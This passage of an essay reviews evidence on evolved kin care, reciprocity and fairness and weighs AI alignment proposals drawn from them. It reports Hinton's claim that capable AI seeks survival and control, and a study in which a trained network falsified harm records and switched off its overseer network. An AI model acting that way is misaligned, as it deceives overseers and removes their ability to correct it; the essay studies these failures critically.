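Later results are mixed. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did. This fits a mechanism that responds to signs of kinship rather than to genes themselves, but it fits familiarity equally well. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* is harder to reconcile with an adaptationist account. It found that years spent with a same-sex sibling predicted disgust and moral judgement about incest, but years spent with an opposite-sex sibling did not. If the aversion exists to prevent inbreeding, it should respond at least as strongly to opposite-sex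 siblings. The paper suggests that people may empathise more with a sibling of their own sex, but notes that it had too little data to test this.

The older evidence comes from two unusual ways of raising children. In 1891 the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together later feel no sexual interest in each other. One test of this came from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that used to raise unrelated children together in small peer groups. Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people from kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. He concluded that the first six years of life mattered, but *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* shows that the evidence for this is weak. Eight of the 14 couples had joined the same group after the age of six, and 12 after the age of three, so the same marriages could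 equally support a cut-off at three.

Marriage statistics also cannot distinguish a lack of desire from a lack of opportunity or other people's disapproval. For a 2009 paper, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people raised in kibbutzim. Many remembered being attracted to members of their peer group, and few described anything like disgust.

Taiwan offers a better test because parents there arranged the marriages. Under a custom known as minor marriage, a family adopted a young girl and raised her alongside the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared thousands of these marriages with ones in which the couple met as adults. The minor marriages produced fewer children and more often ended in divorce, and fertility was higher when the girl had been adopted at a later age. Resentment at being given away might explain some of the difference, and even some of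 the age pattern, since a girl adopted as a baby spent longer in a house where she may have been valued less. But the findings from Taiwan, the kibbutzim and the sibling survey have different weaknesses, and most of them support Westermarck's idea. He was probably right that growing up together reduces sexual desire, but the strength of the effect and the critical age are unsettled.

### The biology of parental care

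Parental care itself has much firmer support, because researchers can switch it on and off in other mammals. A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids pups or attacks them. After about a week with them, she begins to gather and lick them. The hormones of late pregnancy, including oestrogen and prolactin, make a new mother do this at once. In 1979 Cort Pedersen and Arthur Prange produced maternal behaviour in virgin rats within hours by putting the hormone oxytocin into their brains. Damage to the medial preoptic area, a small region at the base of the forebrain, largely abolishes the behaviour. Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues (2014) studied a single type of cell in that region in mice. Destroying those cells greatly reduced care in both sexes, while activating them in males that would otherwise have attacked pups caused the males to groom the pups instead.

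These experiments establish a proximate mechanism about as well as anything in behavioural science does, but the role of any one chemical is less certain. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors, and the animals still formed pairs and reared young. The human evidence comes mostly from brain scans and hormone levels that correlate with parenting, and from trials of oxytocin nasal sprays, whose early results have often failed to replicate. It is reasonable to think that human parents have inherited a version of the same system, but nobody has shown how it produces the feeling that they ought to look after a child.

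### Hinton's proposal

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI maternal instincts. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that any capable AI agent will acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, because both help with almost any other goal. He therefore expects attempts to dominate such systems to fail. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". Fortune (2025) also quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said that evolution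 had put enormous effort into shaping maternal care.

A superintelligent system could remove its own maternal instinct. Hinton argued in 2025 that most AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they would not want people to die. Similarly, a mother would refuse a pill that would end her concern for her baby, since she can foresee what would happen to the baby. This reasoning holds only for changes that a system chooses while it still cares about people and whose results it can predict. A system that rewrites itself to run faster, or trains its own successor, could weaken the instinct by accident.

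Hinton has since sounded less sure. At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which cites a report by the news agency EFE. He still wants AI to care about people even more than about itself, and thinks that almost nobody is working on this, according to Fabbretti (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*. A month earlier, he told *The Atlantic* that the main concern of current systems is to achieve whatever goal people give them, rather than people's well-being, according to Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

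### Objections to the maternal model

Parental care is selective, and Hamilton's rule explains why. Adults say they are more willing to go to jail or give up a kidney for their own child than for a niece or a friend's child, according to research cited in *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood*. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours of the birth and then butts strange lambs away. *Principles of cooperation across systems* notes that mothers and offspring also conflict over how much the offspring gets. In many species, mothers abandon newborns when food is scarce. In terms of Hamilton's rule, c has risen or b has fallen, so r × b no longer exceeds c.

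At a conference in New York in 2026, Hinton said that competition between bands of apes had left humans loyal to their own group and "extremely nasty to the other tribe" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He fears that competition between AI companies will produce systems that are no nicer. But maternal devotion can coexist with hostility to outsiders, which is a difficulty for his proposal. An AI that treated one company's customers, or one country's citizens, as its babies might be ruthless towards everybody else on their behalf.

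A different objection is that parental care evolved because parents and children share genes, and an AI shares none with anyone. Its relatedness to humans (r) is zero, so r × b is zero however large the benefit (b), and kin selection will never favour a costly act of help. Nobody should therefore expect kin selection alone to produce maternal care in AI systems. The objection has less force against building such care deliberately. Adoptive parents love children to whom they are unrelated, because the mechanism responds to closeness and need and cannot detect genes. Developers could in principle build a mechanism that responds to human need without mammals' evolutionary history. They would need some pressure other than shared genes to produce it, and kin selection theory offers no candidates.

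The most practical complaint is that nobody has specified the training. Entrepreneur reported that Hinton said at the outset he did not know how to do it technically. He later compared the task to raising a child. Nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, he points out, so developers should choose their training text just as carefully. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't explain how a system would come to put care for people above its other goals.

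The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects Hinton's mother metaphor altogether. He replied that language models are interactive fiction trained to predict the language of actual beings, and are not beings themselves. If he is right, it is misleading to say that they have instincts, although a system without feelings could still act protectively or fail to. TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine. The metaphor also exaggerates how much babies control. A baby can get its mother up at night by crying, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Hinton says that he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", but that is a reason to prefer assistants for anyone who worries about correcting a faulty system.

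### A mother network and a child network

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, published in November 2026 by Csaba Balogh of Semmelweis University in Hungary, is one of the first attempts to turn the idea into a training method. Balogh reverses the roles, because a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. The network being trained is the child, and another network, the mother, teaches it to put a third party's welfare first.

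In this tiny setting, a few people, starting with Anna and Béla, sometimes get thirsty. When one of them asks for water, the child has two time steps to bring it. The water may be clean or poisoned. At each step the child can give someone water, replace the water, work on its own task for a reward, or do a faster version of that task that gives a slightly larger reward but uses up the remaining time. Giving the right person clean water earns a thank-you with a reward of 3.

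Three components keep the child's own reward from deciding what happens to Anna.

The vocabulary of harm is a fixed list of what counts as harm to the recipient, which people write before any learning starts. A step that causes no harm scores 1, such as when a thirsty person gets clean water. A lapse, in which a request runs out of time, scores 0.2, and poisoning scores 0. The scores depend on what happens to the person, regardless of what anyone reports.

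The learned measure estimates how acceptable each action is once its consequences are taken into account. Its target is 1 minus the smallest harm that the child can still guarantee not to exceed after taking the action, assuming bad luck at every step and good choices from then on. The difference from the immediate grade shows up when the water is poisoned and two steps remain:

| Action | Immediate grade | Grade with lookahead |
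|---|---|---|
| Replace the water | 1 | 1 |
| Work on own task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Work on fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Give the water | 0 | 0 |

The child harms nobody immediately by working on its own task. But that leaves only one step, in which the child can only poison the person or let the request lapse.

The veto then removes every action that scores below one half on the measure, and the child picks whichever remaining action it values most. If every action scores below one half, only those with the highest score stay available. The veto holds however large the reward for harm is, but Balogh shows that weaker arrangements fail when the reward is large enough. With a fixed penalty of 100 for harm, the child prefers harm as soon as its own task is worth more than 103, which is the penalty plus the forgone thank-you. Halving the value of a harmful action fails once a single harmful act offers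 a bonus of more than about 36.

Hamilton's rule weights the recipient's benefit by relatedness (r) and compares it with the cost to the actor, so a large enough cost always outweighs the benefit. A rule of that form fails here, and the design has to depart from evolved care on this point.

Whenever the child proposes a harmful action during upbringing, the mother carries out a correct one instead, and the child's run ends without further reward. The child's measure learns to reproduce her judgements. In the main test, she left after 16 updates, once the measure was accurate enough. The world then grew from two people to four, and the reward for the child's own task rose from 2 to 60. In all five runs, the measure never permitted an action that an exact calculation would have ruled out, and harm stayed at the small unavoidable amount. In a second experiment, further training deliberately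 pushed harmless and harmful replies closer together inside the network. A rule preserved the required judgements by rejecting any update that would spoil them, and the networks completed all 270 speech tasks without saying the harmful word.

The failures are at least as instructive. Balogh gave some trained children a new action that earned a high reward and falsified the record of what had happened to the thirsty person. A child whose measure learned from reports took this action almost constantly, causing about 22 times the unavoidable harm while the reported harm was zero. A child whose measure learned from the person's real condition did not use the action where it would do harm. In another test, the child could switch the mother off during its upbringing, and did so when the thank-you was worth less than about 82% of the reward for its own task. A broader preregistered test, using a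 measure that covered only immediate results, did not pass overall, and one of its five runs kept causing avoidable harm.

Balogh acknowledges that the guarantees require a correct model of each action's consequences, a harm vocabulary supplied by people, and a complete description of the 27 roles that an action can play in this world. If two people can ask at once, the old measure permits harmful actions. A language model would first have to work out from ordinary text who needs what and who might get hurt, and it is still unknown whether large models form a suitable internal description. The guarantees also assume that the veto and the update rule stay protected, which Hinton doubted in October, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them.

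Balogh's paper uses no evolutionary findings, and its theorems do not depend on whether mammals care for their young. It cites an experiment on helping in human infants and chimpanzees, but only as background, and it cites nothing on kin selection. Balogh describes the resulting care as learned in origin and "instinct-like only in function".

### Kin care and the four questions

Findings on parental care and partiality towards relatives replicate, and both behaviours appear in every known society, so they easily satisfy the first two of the four questions about evolutionary claims. The evidence on the specific signs by which people recognise siblings is less consistent. Parental care also does well on the question of separating adaptation from learning, because experimenters can produce it in inexperienced animals by changing hormones or activating particular cells. The asymmetry between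 older and younger siblings is decent evidence of adaptation too, though a single pattern in survey data should not carry much weight.

Of the proposals, Hinton's would change least if the evolutionary explanation behind it were false. Mothers are evidence that a more capable creature can reliably serve a helpless one, whatever the reason they do so. The explanation becomes useful when a designer considers copying the mammalian form of care, because it predicts that such care would favour some recipients over others and stop when it became too burdensome. Designers who want neither trait have to decide for themselves whom the system should protect and which burdens must never count against protecting them.

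## Reciprocity, fairness and punishment

Kin selection cannot explain why a woman would give up a day to mend an unrelated neighbour's roof. Trivers's theory of reciprocal altruism can, because it shows that selection can favour such a sacrifice if the help is likely enough to be returned. Game theory specifies how likely the return must be.

### The repeated donation game

Two players meet, and each decides whether to help the other. A player who helps loses c, and the other gains b, where b is larger than c. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability w. If they are certain to meet only once, a selfish player should refuse, because refusing avoids losing c whatever the other player does.

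Now suppose that one of them is a conditional cooperator, who helps in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the partner did last time. A partner who always helps gains b − c per round. The game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so this partner can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A partner who never helps gets b in the first round and nothing after that. Helping therefore pays better if

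(b − c)/(1 − w) > b.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − wb, which simplifies to

w > c/b.

A craftier partner could cheat in one round and make amends in the next, but steady helping beats that under exactly the same condition.

In the roof example, a day at home was worth 4 to the neighbour and his help was worth 9 to the woman, so c is 4, b is 9 and the threshold is 4/9, or about 44%. If the two have an 80% chance of needing each other again, the game lasts five rounds on average. Helping then brings in 25 and cheating brings in 9. If the chance is only 30%, because he is thinking of moving away, helping brings in about 7 and cheating still brings in 9. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed laboratory experiments on these games in 2018 and found that, as predicted, people cooperated more when another round was more likely.

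The condition can also be written wb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. But it explains only how conditional cooperation lasts once it is common. Among people who never help, a lone conditional cooperator loses 4 in the first round and gets nothing back. Robert Axelrod and Hamilton pointed out in 1981 that conditional cooperation could still spread if cooperators tended to meet each other. With an 80% chance of another round, a cooperator who meets other conditional cooperators in a fraction p of her games has an expected payoff of 25p − 4(1 − p). This exceeds the zero that non-helpers earn from one another when p is above 4/29, or about 14%.

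Reciprocity also doesn't settle the terms of the exchange. Suppose the neighbour does turn up, but only does 60% of a day's work each time. He loses 2.4 and the woman gains 5.4 from his work, while she still loses 4 and he gains 9 from hers. Each round leaves her 1.4 better off and him 6.6 better off. She can expect 7 in total from carrying on and 5.4 from cheating him, so she carries on and the arrangement is stable, though most people would call it unfair.

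### Partner choice and equal shares

The woman might do better to look for another neighbour. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) base a theory of fairness on this ability to choose partners. They propose that morality is an adaptation to an environment in which people competed to be chosen for joint ventures. Those who offered partners less than others did would be left without partners, and those who offered more would be exploited, so the best strategy was to share costs and benefits impartially.

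An example shows why the shares are nearly equal. Two people find 10 units of food together, and one of them, chosen at random, proposes how to divide it. The other can accept or leave to find a new partner, which takes time worth 0.5 units to her. In her next venture she is as likely to be the proposer as the responder, so she can expect 5 units on average, whatever the usual split is. That makes leaving worth 4.5 units to her, so she will refuse anything less and a sensible proposer offers 4.5. The less time it takes to find a new partner, the closer the offer gets to half.

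This depends on luck deciding who proposes. If the same people are always in the weaker position, they can walk away only to another poor offer, and the argument no longer holds for them. Each person's outside option, meaning what they could get elsewhere, therefore matters as much as the freedom to choose. *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* uses outside options to explain the awkward laboratory finding that people competing to be chosen as partners often become too generous or too selfish instead of settling on equal shares. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, Debove, Baumard and André (2017) apply a partner-choice model to another part of fairness, the idea that people who contribute more should receive more.

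Adults seem to choose partners partly for fairness. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, let people choose between partners who differed in wealth and in how fairly they shared money. When two partners were equally fair, people usually took the richer one. When the choice was between a rich, stingy partner and a poor, fair one, they put fairness first, especially if the partners' wealth was likely to change. That makes sense if fairness predicts future treatment better than present wealth does. Children's choices fit the theory less well. *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* found that children would pass over a fair partner who was bad at the task.

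DeScioli (2013) raises a harder problem. If outside options determine what people consider fair, then judgements of fairness should follow supply and demand, but people often think that prices in competitive markets are unfair. In a 1986 survey, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked about a hardware shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. The shop's outside options have improved, since plenty of other customers would now pay $20, yet 82% of respondents called the increase unfair. Supporters of partner choice could answer that the mechanism evolved for lasting partnerships and misfires in shops, but they would need separate evidence for this mismatch.

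### Ultimatum games in fifteen societies

Economists study fairness with the ultimatum game, which resembles the food example except that the players can't find another partner. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. According to *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, most proposers offer 40–50%, and responders tend to refuse offers below 30%.

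Responders care about more than the amount. *Fairness overrides reputation* describes experiments in which a proposer could choose between only two divisions, one of which was always $8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder. Responders refused the $2 much more often when the proposer could have chosen an equal split than when the alternative was to keep all $10. In the original version, by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, the refusal rates were 44% and 9%. Many people seem to have been responding to how the proposer had treated them.

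Most of these participants were students in rich countries. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Behaviour did not fit pure self-interest in any of them, but the societies had no common standard for a fair share. An earlier report on the project, *In Search of Homo Economicus*, reported average offers from 26% to 58%, compared with about 44% in industrialised societies. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon made the lowest offers, and responders hardly ever refused them. The highest came from Lamalera in Indonesia, where villagers hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half and some responders refused these offers. The researchers linked this to local gift-giving,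 in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation.

People cooperated more in the games in societies where they bought and sold more in markets and gained more from working together in daily life. These two features accounted for much of the variation. Differences between individuals in the same society explained little.

This variation in offers counts against the view that selection gave humans a fixed preference for equal shares. Partner choice can accommodate it more easily, because a Machiguenga farmer and a Lamalera whaler may understand the same game differently. If one sees a windfall and the other a joint catch, the same sense of fairness could lead them to different offers. But the offers alone fit just as well with the explanation that people learn their society's norms and apply them in the game.

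### Generosity towards strangers

Players in these games are usually anonymous and meet only once, so reciprocity gives them no reason to be generous. One popular explanation for their generosity was that people have an evolved concern for reputation that reacts automatically to signs of an observer. In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported that people gave money to a stranger more often when the computer screen showed a pair of stylised eyes. The following year Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put pictures above an honesty box for coffee in a university department. People paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the picture showed eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers.

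In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments in two meta-analyses and found no evidence that artificial eyes affected how much people gave or whether they gave at all. Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox (2019) did find that watching eyes reduced antisocial behaviour such as littering by about a third, so the pictures may still have some use as a deterrent. But the experiments with eyes no longer support explanations of why people are kind to strangers.

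Andrew Delton and colleagues offered a better explanation in 2011, starting from the fact that people can seldom be sure they will not meet again. With the roof numbers, a person who cheats someone she would have met again gets 9 instead of 25, a loss of 16. If she helps someone she will never see again, she loses only 4. She should help whenever the chance that the relationship will last is above 4/20, or 20%. Someone disposed to follow this rule will be generous to many people she never meets again. The reasoning is good, but it shows only that such a disposition could have evolved. People may also be kind to strangers because their parents taught them to be.

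### Children who refuse unequal shares

If a sense of fairness develops reliably, it should appear in children from very different places. Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The children in each pair sat on opposite sides of an apparatus that held sweets or other small treats. One child could accept the division on offer or refuse it, in which case neither child got anything. Some of the children making this choice were offered one treat for themselves and four for the other child, and others were offered the reverse. The researchers compared how often children refused these unequal divisions with how often they refused one treat each.

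In all seven societies that Blake and colleagues studied, children gave up a treat to stop another child getting more. They did this by age four to six in the United States and Canada, but only from around ten in Mexico. Children refused to get more than the other child in only three of the societies (the United States, Canada and Uganda), and this behaviour appeared several years later. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, so children there may have picked up a Western norm, though Blake and colleagues do not rule out a local source.

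The widespread reaction has the weaker claim to be called fairness. A child who throws away a treat so that another child loses four may be objecting to an unfair division, but may also be acting from spite or protecting a position against a rival. Refusing four treats because the other child would get one clearly means giving something up for equality, or at least for a reputation for it, but this reaction varied far more between societies. None of the seven was a society of foragers or herders, so it is still a guess that even the first reaction is universal.

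Researchers have had little success so far in finding the selection pressure behind the aversion to having more than others. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) first confirmed that Finnish children will throw away a treat to avoid having more than someone else. They then asked the 120 children, aged 4 to 8, to divide five erasers between themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger. The children could divide them equally only by throwing one away. If kin selection or reciprocity had shaped the aversion, the children should have treated siblings, or peers who could return a favour, differently from strangers. The results supported neither explanation.

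### Cucumbers and grapes

A trait that humans share with other primates probably has deep evolutionary roots, which is why a 2003 experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal became so famous. They tested five female capuchin monkeys that had been trained to trade tokens for food. When one monkey got cucumber and saw her partner get a grape for the same token, she often refused to continue, and sometimes threw the cucumber back. Brosnan and de Waal took this as a protest at unequal treatment.

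A monkey could refuse cucumber simply because she can see a grape and isn't getting it, whether or not her partner gets one. Researchers can test this by showing her a grape that no other monkey receives, for example by putting it in an empty cage.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the original data from 23 studies of this type, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. Their estimates for all species together, as changes in the odds that an animal would refuse, were:

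| Comparison | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

Animals refused more often when they could see better food, and it made no detectable difference whether another animal got it. Chimpanzees and capuchins, the two most-tested species, also showed no significant reaction to unequal treatment when Ritov and colleagues analysed them separately.

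The intervals are wide enough to allow for a modest effect, and the team had planned only the first comparison in advance. The analysis excluded tasks in which animals work together for food and all research on dogs, which has often reported reactions to unequal treatment. It also lacked data from seven eligible studies, though only one of those had reported a positive result. A year earlier, Brosnan (2023) argued in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice* that individuals of some other species do mind when a partner does better. She may still be right about some of them. But designers should no longer use the cucumber video as evidence that a sense of fairness predates humans.

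Frustration plays some part in human refusals too. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* points out that people also turn down poor shares when nobody else's share is at stake. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, describe an experiment in which adults refused many low ultimatum offers from a computer, but even more from a human. The animal studies have failed to show a similar difference.

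### Punishment by bystanders

Refusing a low offer punishes the person who made it. People may also punish on behalf of others, and several theories of human cooperation depend on their willingness to do so.

In the basic experiment, a public goods game, each of four players has 20 tokens to keep or put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. In a version that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, players could also pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another player. Groups changed after every round, so punishers could not benefit later if a free rider began contributing more. Many players punished free riders anyway. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and declined otherwise.

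Those punishers had lost money to the free riders, whereas Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) studied bystanders who had not. One player had 100 points and could give some to a second player, who had none. A third player watched with 50 points and could spend them to reduce the first player's total. Almost two thirds of bystanders punished a player who gave away less than half, and they punished more severely when the division was more unequal.

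The bystanders in these experiments had little to do except punish. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that the games show what people will do when an experimenter gives them a cheap, safe way to fine someone, and that anthropologists have little evidence of comparable punishment in small societies. People there mostly gossip about offenders, mock them or avoid them. People usually lose little by avoiding someone, and under partner choice they can even gain.

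Eric Pedersen and colleagues (2018) tested whether bystanders punish when the experiment doesn't make punishment the obvious thing to do. Across five experiments, people who were insulted by a stranger got angry and retaliated, and people who saw a friend insulted did the same to a lesser degree. People who saw a stranger insulted felt some anger but did not punish the offender. This is evidence against the claim that selection gave humans an impartial urge to enforce norms. It fits better with the theory of anger as bargaining, since a bystander has no reason to bargain over how one stranger treats another.

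People don't reliably punish the right person. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In every city, people punished free riders. In some, including Athens and Muscat, they also spent heavily on punishing players who had contributed at least as much as they did, which Herrmann and colleagues called antisocial punishment. Some of it looked like free riders taking revenge on people they suspected of having punished them. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

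The same opportunity for punishment sustained cooperation in one city but did little for it in another. An evolved taste for punishment, if there is one, can explain that difference only in combination with local institutions and norms.

### A contractualist proposal for AI

If fairness is roughly what people free to choose their partners would agree to, a designer might train an AI system to look for such agreements. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a proposal of this kind in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism, as they use the term, holds that people with different values can decide what to do by considering what they would all agree to under ideal bargaining conditions. An AI system cannot assemble everybody affected by each decision, so Levine and colleagues want it to approximate the agreement, and to put more effort into doing so when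 the stakes justify it.

They offer one way to make the ideal precise, which comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash. For each person affected, take the gain in utility (Δu) from an arrangement compared with having no agreement. The best arrangement is the one with the largest product

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N.

In the roof-mending example, the product of the two sides' gains is 5 × 5 = 25 if both work full days, and 6.6 × 1.4, or about 9, under the lopsided deal. A deal that leaves someone no better off scores zero, however much the others gain.

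Working this out takes time and computation, so the system should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for both. Following an existing rule takes little time or computation. Simulating a negotiation takes more, and asking the actual people usually takes the most.

Levine and colleagues tested this by prompting four models from 2025. In the first 130 test cases, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to a neighbour's property. In the easy cases, Hank would get less than $20 for serious damage, such as breaking all the windows, and the right answer was to refuse. In the hard cases, he would get more than $1 million for something like sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn, and the right answer was to do it, because the neighbour would supposedly agree to a deal that benefited both of them. Another 240 cases involved AI agents,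 for example one deciding whether to open a protected file belonging to a collaborator it could not reach.

When prompted to apply simple rules, the models used little computation and did well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. When prompted to simulate a bargain, they were nearly perfect on both but used the most computation. When allowed to choose between the two methods, they got results in between, with high accuracy on easy cases and less computation than simulating a bargain.

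These scores are weak evidence that the answers were right. Levine and colleagues set the answer key by asking what would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to find just that and treat it as the moral answer. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow the procedure. The prompt also had them imagine bargainers with perfect information, which an agent that opens the protected file doesn't have. The file's owner may have had a reason for protecting it that is unknown to the agent, and a designer might well prefer an agent that waits and asks.

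In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a family of approaches that includes contractualist models, but they describe these approaches as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

The proposal barely relies on evolution. Levine and colleagues mention evolutionary biologists, alongside philosophers and economists, among those who have arrived at contractualism, and they cite a paper by Jean-Baptiste André and others that treats moral thinking as an evolved way of maximising Nash's product. But they adopt contractualism mainly on ethical grounds, because a fair agreement prevents one party from imposing its values on the rest. They also claim that people today understand many rules as rough substitutes for agreements and accept exceptions to which everyone affected would consent. Their example is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the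 neighbours have been invited to a New Year's party and are happy for it to run late, enforcing the ban serves no one. An AI system that reasoned this way would misread human rules if the psychological claim were false, but it would work equally well whether people evolved to think like this or learned it from their parents.

The evolutionary theory does help expose a weakness in Nash's product, though. In partner choice, equal shares depend on equal outside options, and the same is true of Nash's product. Suppose two people can share 10 if they agree, and without an agreement one would have 4 and the other nothing. If x is the better-off person's share, the product is (x − 4)(10 − x), which is largest when x is 7, so the other person gets 3. A system that took existing outside options as its starting point would carry existing inequality into the agreements it proposed, and designers cannot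 use the formula to decide which starting point is fair.

### Which of these findings a designer can use

Reciprocity has the best theory of the three. The condition w > c/b can be derived mathematically, and people do cooperate more when they expect to meet again. A designer can use the theory to predict how people, or AI agents that pursue their own rewards, will behave in repeated dealings. But reciprocity would be a bad value to copy, because an assistant that was honest only with customers likely to return would have reason to cheat the others, such as tourists.

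There is good evidence that people care about fairness, but much weaker evidence that this concern is a particular adaptation. People in many societies will give up a reward to avoid getting a worse deal than someone else, so there is good reason to expect resentment if an AI system visibly favours some users. Ideas of a fair share vary too much for a developer to take a standard from evolution, or from raters in a single city such as Boston. Partner choice is a plausible explanation of why people care about fairness, but animal studies and the experiments in which children divided erasers give it little support.

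Punishment by bystanders is the weakest basis for a design decision. People readily punish as bystanders in games built around such punishment, but they tend not to when researchers don't invite it, and in some places they punish those who cooperate most. Anyone who wants an AI system to report or penalise wrongdoing by third parties will have to justify that on ethical and legal grounds, not by claiming that human nature demands it.

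## How much of moral judgement is built in before learning

Schoolchildren and adults have had years to pick up what their society expects, so it is hard to rule out learning as the source of their views on fairness and punishment. Babies have had much less time, so if they already favour those who behave well, part of moral judgement probably develops without teaching. A designer who wants an AI system to end up with human values needs to know what people start with.

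### The nativist case

Nativists hold that part of moral judgement is innate, meaning that it develops without teaching. Their best-known evidence is a puppet experiment that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Babies watched a wooden shape with large eyes try and fail to climb a steep hill. In some scenes a helper pushed it up from below, and in others a hinderer pushed it down from above. Once the babies lost interest, an experimenter let them reach for either the helper or the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. As Damian Scarf and colleagues recount in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), babies also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. Hamlin's team concluded that the ability to evaluate individuals by how they treat others is innate.

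The legal scholar John Mikhail argues for innate moral knowledge without relying on evidence from babies. He draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar. Children come to follow grammatical rules that nobody explained to them and that their parents could not state, so Chomsky inferred that they are born with strong limits on the grammars they will consider. Mikhail thinks children acquire moral rules in a similar way.

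Mikhail's main examples are versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In a large online survey that Mikhail ran with Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman and others (2007), about 85% of participants thought it permissible to switch the trolley and about 12% thought it permissible to push the man. Most could not give a reason for treating the two cases differently.

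Mikhail proposes that the mind first turns each story into a structured description of who caused what, which effects the person intended as ends or means, and which were side effects. It then applies rules like those found in law. One forbids intentional battery, meaning harmful contact without consent. Another, the principle of double effect, permits an otherwise acceptable act with a harmful side effect if the good outweighs the harm and there is no better option. Pushing the man is battery, and his body is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Few parents teach their children to distinguish means from side effects, yet children of three or four already judge acts differently when the intentions differ but the results are the same. Mikhail concludes that much of the system is innate.

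The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues showed in 2016 how a child might learn one such distinction from ordinary scolding. Suppose a child is trying to work out whether a household rule forbids only making a mess, or also forbids leaving a mess that somebody else made. The wider rule covers, say, three times as many situations. If it were the real rule, only about a third of the examples the child hears should be about making messes. But all of them are. Each example is therefore three times as likely under the narrow rule, and after four of them the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of

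3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

A child could learn a moral rule that treats doing something differently from allowing it, even if nobody explains the difference. This weakens the claim that children could not have learned their moral distinctions. But the child must already be able to tell doing from allowing to compare that rule with one that treats them alike, so something has to be built in. It could be a general way of understanding actions rather than a set of moral rules.

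### The hill study in 37 laboratories

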